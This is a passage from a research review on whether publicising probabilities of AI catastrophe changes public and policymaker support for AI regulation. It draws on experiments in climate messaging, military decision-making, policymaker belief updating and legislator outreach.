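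News of progress may also have offsetting effects, because falling emissions suggest both that the danger is shrinking and that climate policies work. A 1% chance of AI catastrophe suggests only that the danger is small, unless the writer explains that the chance is low because companies or governments are taking precautions.

Explaining how a policy works seems to increase support more than describing the danger does. In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that showed only the effects of climate change did not. But even successful messages have small effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, with 13,544 Americans, found that most of the ten messages it tested shifted attitudes, policy support and similar outcomes by 1 to 4 percentage points.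 None reliably increased real-money donations.

### A registered trial on climate doom

*Climate Doom and Policy Support*, a trial that Bilén and colleagues registered in October 2025, tests something close to the claim about low figures. Some respondents receive projections of the effects of climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Others receive the same projections plus forecasts of economic and population growth. In standard forecasts, the world becomes much richer this century despite climate change, so the added forecasts should reassure anyone who expects society to collapse.

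Bilén and colleagues predict that this fuller picture will raise support for moderate policies, such as product labels and a modest carbon tax, and lower support for drastic ones, such as large carbon taxes and bans on fossil fuels. That result would suggest that reassurance makes people more selective about policy rather than less willing to act. Surveys on AI suggest the same division, because people's estimates of extinction risk predict support for a pause better than they predict support for a regulatory agency.

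An AI study could copy several features of this trial. Besides answering policy questions, participants choose between keeping a bonus and using it to reduce carbon emissions, report their emotions and what they believe scientists project, and take a follow-up survey. The plan is to recruit 10,000 Americans through YouGov, with 3,000 reading the fuller version and 3,000 in its control group, enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 percentage points between the two groups. The registration gives no results, though participants were due to receive the information in the last two months of 2025.

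Even this trial won't show the effect of lowering a stated probability from 20% to 1%, because it varies the context of the projections and not the odds of a disaster.

### How closely these risks resemble AI

| Case | Does one person's action help? | Who bears the harm? | How firm were people's priors? | What did researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 precautions | Yes, directly | The person and their contacts | Loose, and far above expert estimates | Stated willingness |
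| Voting game | Sometimes | The player's team | No prior, since each contest was new | Spending $1 to vote |
| Climate policy in Spain | Hardly at all | Everyone, mostly in future | Fairly firm | Opinion |
| AI regulation | Hardly at all | Everyone | Loose | Usually opinion |

Support for AI regulation most resembles support for climate policy, because in both cases people say what they want the government to do about a danger they can't reduce much by themselves. Avoiding a crowd during a pandemic, by contrast, benefits a person immediately, and whether that benefit seems worth having depends on how likely they are to be infected anyway. For AI, the corresponding doubt is whether regulation would work. The fatalism that Akesson and colleagues found could therefore reappear among people who think AI companies or foreign governments would ignore any rules, but probably not among people who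 expect the rules to work.

Differences in the kind of harm complicate the comparison. Extinction from AI would kill the respondent too, whereas warming in 2100 isn't a personal danger for most adults. People who expect an AI catastrophe within their lifetimes may respond to a forecast more like people in a pandemic, while those who see it as a problem for later generations may respond more like the Spanish sample.

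Public views on AI risk are unsettled, much more like views on COVID-19 in early 2020 than views on climate change. Only 2% of the Spanish respondents denied that the climate was changing, and most had heard about it for decades. People with settled views also accept news selectively. In an experiment that gave Americans different projections of future warming, those who doubted the threat changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and those most convinced of it did the opposite. By contrast, a change in the question moved the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million. A forecast could shift such estimates a great deal, so the absence of an effect in Spain may understate the effect of a p(doom). This difference from climate change should shrink as more people form a view about AI.

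The experiments had different results on whether opinions or actions are easier to change. In the elections research, forecasts had little effect on what people said they would do but affected who paid $1 to vote in a game. In the climate megastudy, messages changed opinions but had no reliable effect on donations. A study of p(doom) that measured only policy support or only donations could therefore miss an effect on the other. The voting game suggests a cheap way to measure both. Researchers could ask people whether they favour an AI safety law, then give them $1 to keep or pass on to a group campaigning for it.

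## Evidence on policymakers

No published experiment appears to have shown policymakers different probabilities of AI catastrophe and then measured their support for regulation. The closest experiment varied the stated odds and measured officials' support for military missions.

### Missions with different odds

For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) recruited 407 national security officials at military colleges, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel. In the main sample, 208 officials read three made-up proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers randomly varied the chances stated in each. In the hostage scenario, for example, the stated chance that the hostages were at the suspected site was 80%, 65% or 50%.

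Officials generally supported the proposals when the odds were good and opposed them when the odds were poor, so they clearly took probability into account. But it is much easier to tell 50% from 80% than 0.1% from 5%. The compound in Syria was also imaginary, so officials had no prior beliefs about it. An official who has followed the AI debate for years might respond much less to one more probability estimate.

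### Numbers instead of words

Friedman and colleagues also randomly varied whether they gave the chances in words, such as "likely", or as percentages. Some intelligence analysts avoid percentages because they fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to take risks. The researchers found no sign of this, and where the format made a clear difference, percentages made people more cautious.

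| Who answered | Proposals | Change in support with numbers (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10, not significant |
| The same officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

The −0.92 could be due to chance, since it is one of nine such comparisons in the main sample, but the result was almost the same in the second group of officials. Numbers also made that group more willing to wait for further information, raising the average from 3.14 to 4.11.

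Part of the difference may come from how people interpreted the words. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35%, but a review they cite found that people usually take it to mean about 16%. Officials who saw the number may therefore have thought the raid more likely to hurt civilians than those who saw the word. Officials who saw numbers could also easily multiply the 65% chance that the hostages were there by the 80% chance of rescuing them alive and get 52%, which sounds worse than "likely" and "very likely".

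Vague words would be a bigger problem for AI, because the lowest term on the scale the officials used, "remote", covers every probability up to 14%. It would cover the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 5%. A minister who hears that the risk is remote might worry more after learning that the adviser meant 5%, or less if the adviser meant 0.1%.

It's also unclear whether numbers would make officials more cautious about allowing powerful AI models or about restricting them. Caution would lead officials to favour regulation if the proposal were to allow such a model's release, but to wait if it were a costly ban.

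In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme estimates, averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Their error scores were 14% worse, mostly because of the weakest forecasters. An official who has to put a number on AI catastrophe might therefore sound more certain than the evidence allows. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

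### Good news and wide margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or aid-agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated the effect again.

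This design measures the learning rate, λ. An ideal reasoner, in the standard Bayesian model, sets it at

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the prior}}{\text{variance of the prior} + \text{variance of the new evidence}}.$$

If someone's prior and the new evidence are equally uncertain, λ, the weight they put on the new evidence, is 0.5. If the evidence has twice the standard deviation of the prior, λ falls to 0.2. So the same result should change people's minds less when it comes with a wider margin of error.

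Participants gave more weight to good news, meaning results better than they had expected. In one analysis, λ was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. The gap shrank to 0.08 and was no longer significant when Vivalt and Coville included only participants whose λ was between 0 and 1. The evidence that participants paid too little attention to margins of error was noisier and often not significant.

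The policymakers' biases did not differ significantly from those of the other professionals or of a sample of online workers. This is some reason to think that experiments on the public are informative about officials, though with only about 80 policymakers, the study could have missed sizeable differences. But the policymakers started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

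For an official who would rather not regulate AI, a low probability of catastrophe is good news. Suppose λ is 0.47 for good news and 0.30 for bad, and the official starts at 10%. A figure of 1% lowers their estimate by 4.2 percentage points, to 5.8%, while a figure of 19% raises it by only 2.7 points. Viscusi's experiment on conflicting risk information found the opposite bias: people gave more weight to the higher risk. Perhaps people are optimistic about programmes they want to succeed and pessimistic about dangers to themselves, and either tendency could affect how an official thinks about AI.

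Margins of error mattered more when participants had money to allocate. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 people to divide a real sum among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. Participants who saw study results with wide margins of error allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

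The security officials also wanted more information when they saw numerical probabilities. If policymakers respond to AI forecasts the same way, learning that these range from 0.12% to 20% could lead them to fund more research on AI risk before they back a law. A survey that asked only about the law would record this as a drop in support.

### Emails and briefings for legislators

The main experiment on AI with elected politicians, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, with an invitation to a webinar. Their companion article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes the six versions of the email.

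Some legislators received an email with a narrative, such as an account of competition between the US and China or the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails stressed economic competition and others stressed ethics, but this made no difference to engagement.

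Expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%, compared with the control emails. These increases are relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, 6.7% of the narrative group would have. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

Engagement here means clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. An aide may have clicked the link, and legislators who oppose regulation have as much reason to read about it as those who support it. Messages that attract attention can even reduce support. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narratives could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

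Numbers may also attract politicians' attention. In *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, Senninger and Seeberg emailed election candidates offering a report on climate change or schools, randomly varied the kind of information each email highlighted, and tracked who clicked. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Why Politicians Click*, statistics and public opinion drew the most interest. Putting a probability of AI catastrophe in the subject line might therefore get more policymakers to open an email, whether or not it increased their support for regulation.

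*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how ControlAI, a campaign group that warns superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to back a public statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 had signed in support of binding regulation by May 2026, so warnings of extinction evidently don't put every politician off. But ControlAI had no control group, and those who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who didn't.

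Even when policymakers sign their support, a law is still far off. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent superintelligent AI. Such bills very rarely become law because parliament has so little time for them, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### What officials expect from AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

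| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Pessimism rose by 20 points and support for regulation by 18. ChatGPT's release and the publicity around it could have caused both increases, so these figures don't show that pessimism increased support for regulation.

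Across the two years, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 56% expected a higher chance of war between great powers, while 62% expected more innovation. Human extinction was not among the 17 specific impacts in the survey, so the answers don't show how likely officials thought it was. Most of them had reasons to want regulation that would still apply if their p(doom) were low.

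Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about policy. Roniger found a similar pattern among the public. If party affects views on regulation more than perceived danger does, changing an official's estimate of the danger may have little effect on their support for regulation.

Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of UK members of parliament, found that only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. People who feel uninformed may rely more on an expert's number, as the less confident American workers did with forecasts of job losses.

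Which forecasters policymakers trust could depend on their party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked 129 state legislators which groups they thought were most important to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while both parties were equally willing to hear from academics about AI's ethical and social effects. A reassuring forecast from an AI company might therefore influence Republicans more than Democrats, while one from a university might influence both parties.

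In the same survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it. 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation, and most other Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

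Low response rates also help explain why no experiment has tested the effect of p(doom) figures on policymakers. If 129 legislators were split into two groups, one shown a low figure and the other a high one, the difference in their support for a law would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Even with 504 local officials split into three groups, the margin would be about nine points. Hatz and colleagues' survey included an experiment, but its outcome was officials' view of AI's overall long-term effect, not their support for regulation.

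### From public opinion to policy

Suppose a low p(doom) reduces public support for mandatory safety standards from 78%, the level in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, to 73%. A politician who follows the majority would still support the standards. The drop would affect an election only if some of the people who changed their minds also changed their vote over AI. If one in 50 of them did, a candidate who favours the standards would lose 0.1% of the vote (5% × 1/50). If one in five did, the candidate would lose 1%, which could decide a close race.

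The share is probably nearer the low end, judging by the title of Battiston and colleagues' study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. But their data are from late 2024, and AI may well have become more important to voters since then.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, reports that US state legislators respond to national politicians as well as to their constituents, and especially to politically engaged partisans. A forecast that discouraged only the most active people could therefore affect legislators even if poll results barely changed. If 1% of a legislator's constituents write letters about AI and a fifth of them stop, the legislator receives 20% fewer letters, but a poll would change by at most 0.2 percentage points.

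A low stated probability of catastrophe could also affect policy without changing public opinion. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) found that experts largely drove the early US policy agenda on AI and that the public did not appear to play a key role in shaping specific policies. This research predates ChatGPT, and public pressure may matter more now. But where experts still set the agenda, a forecast that persuades a few advisers could change a bill.
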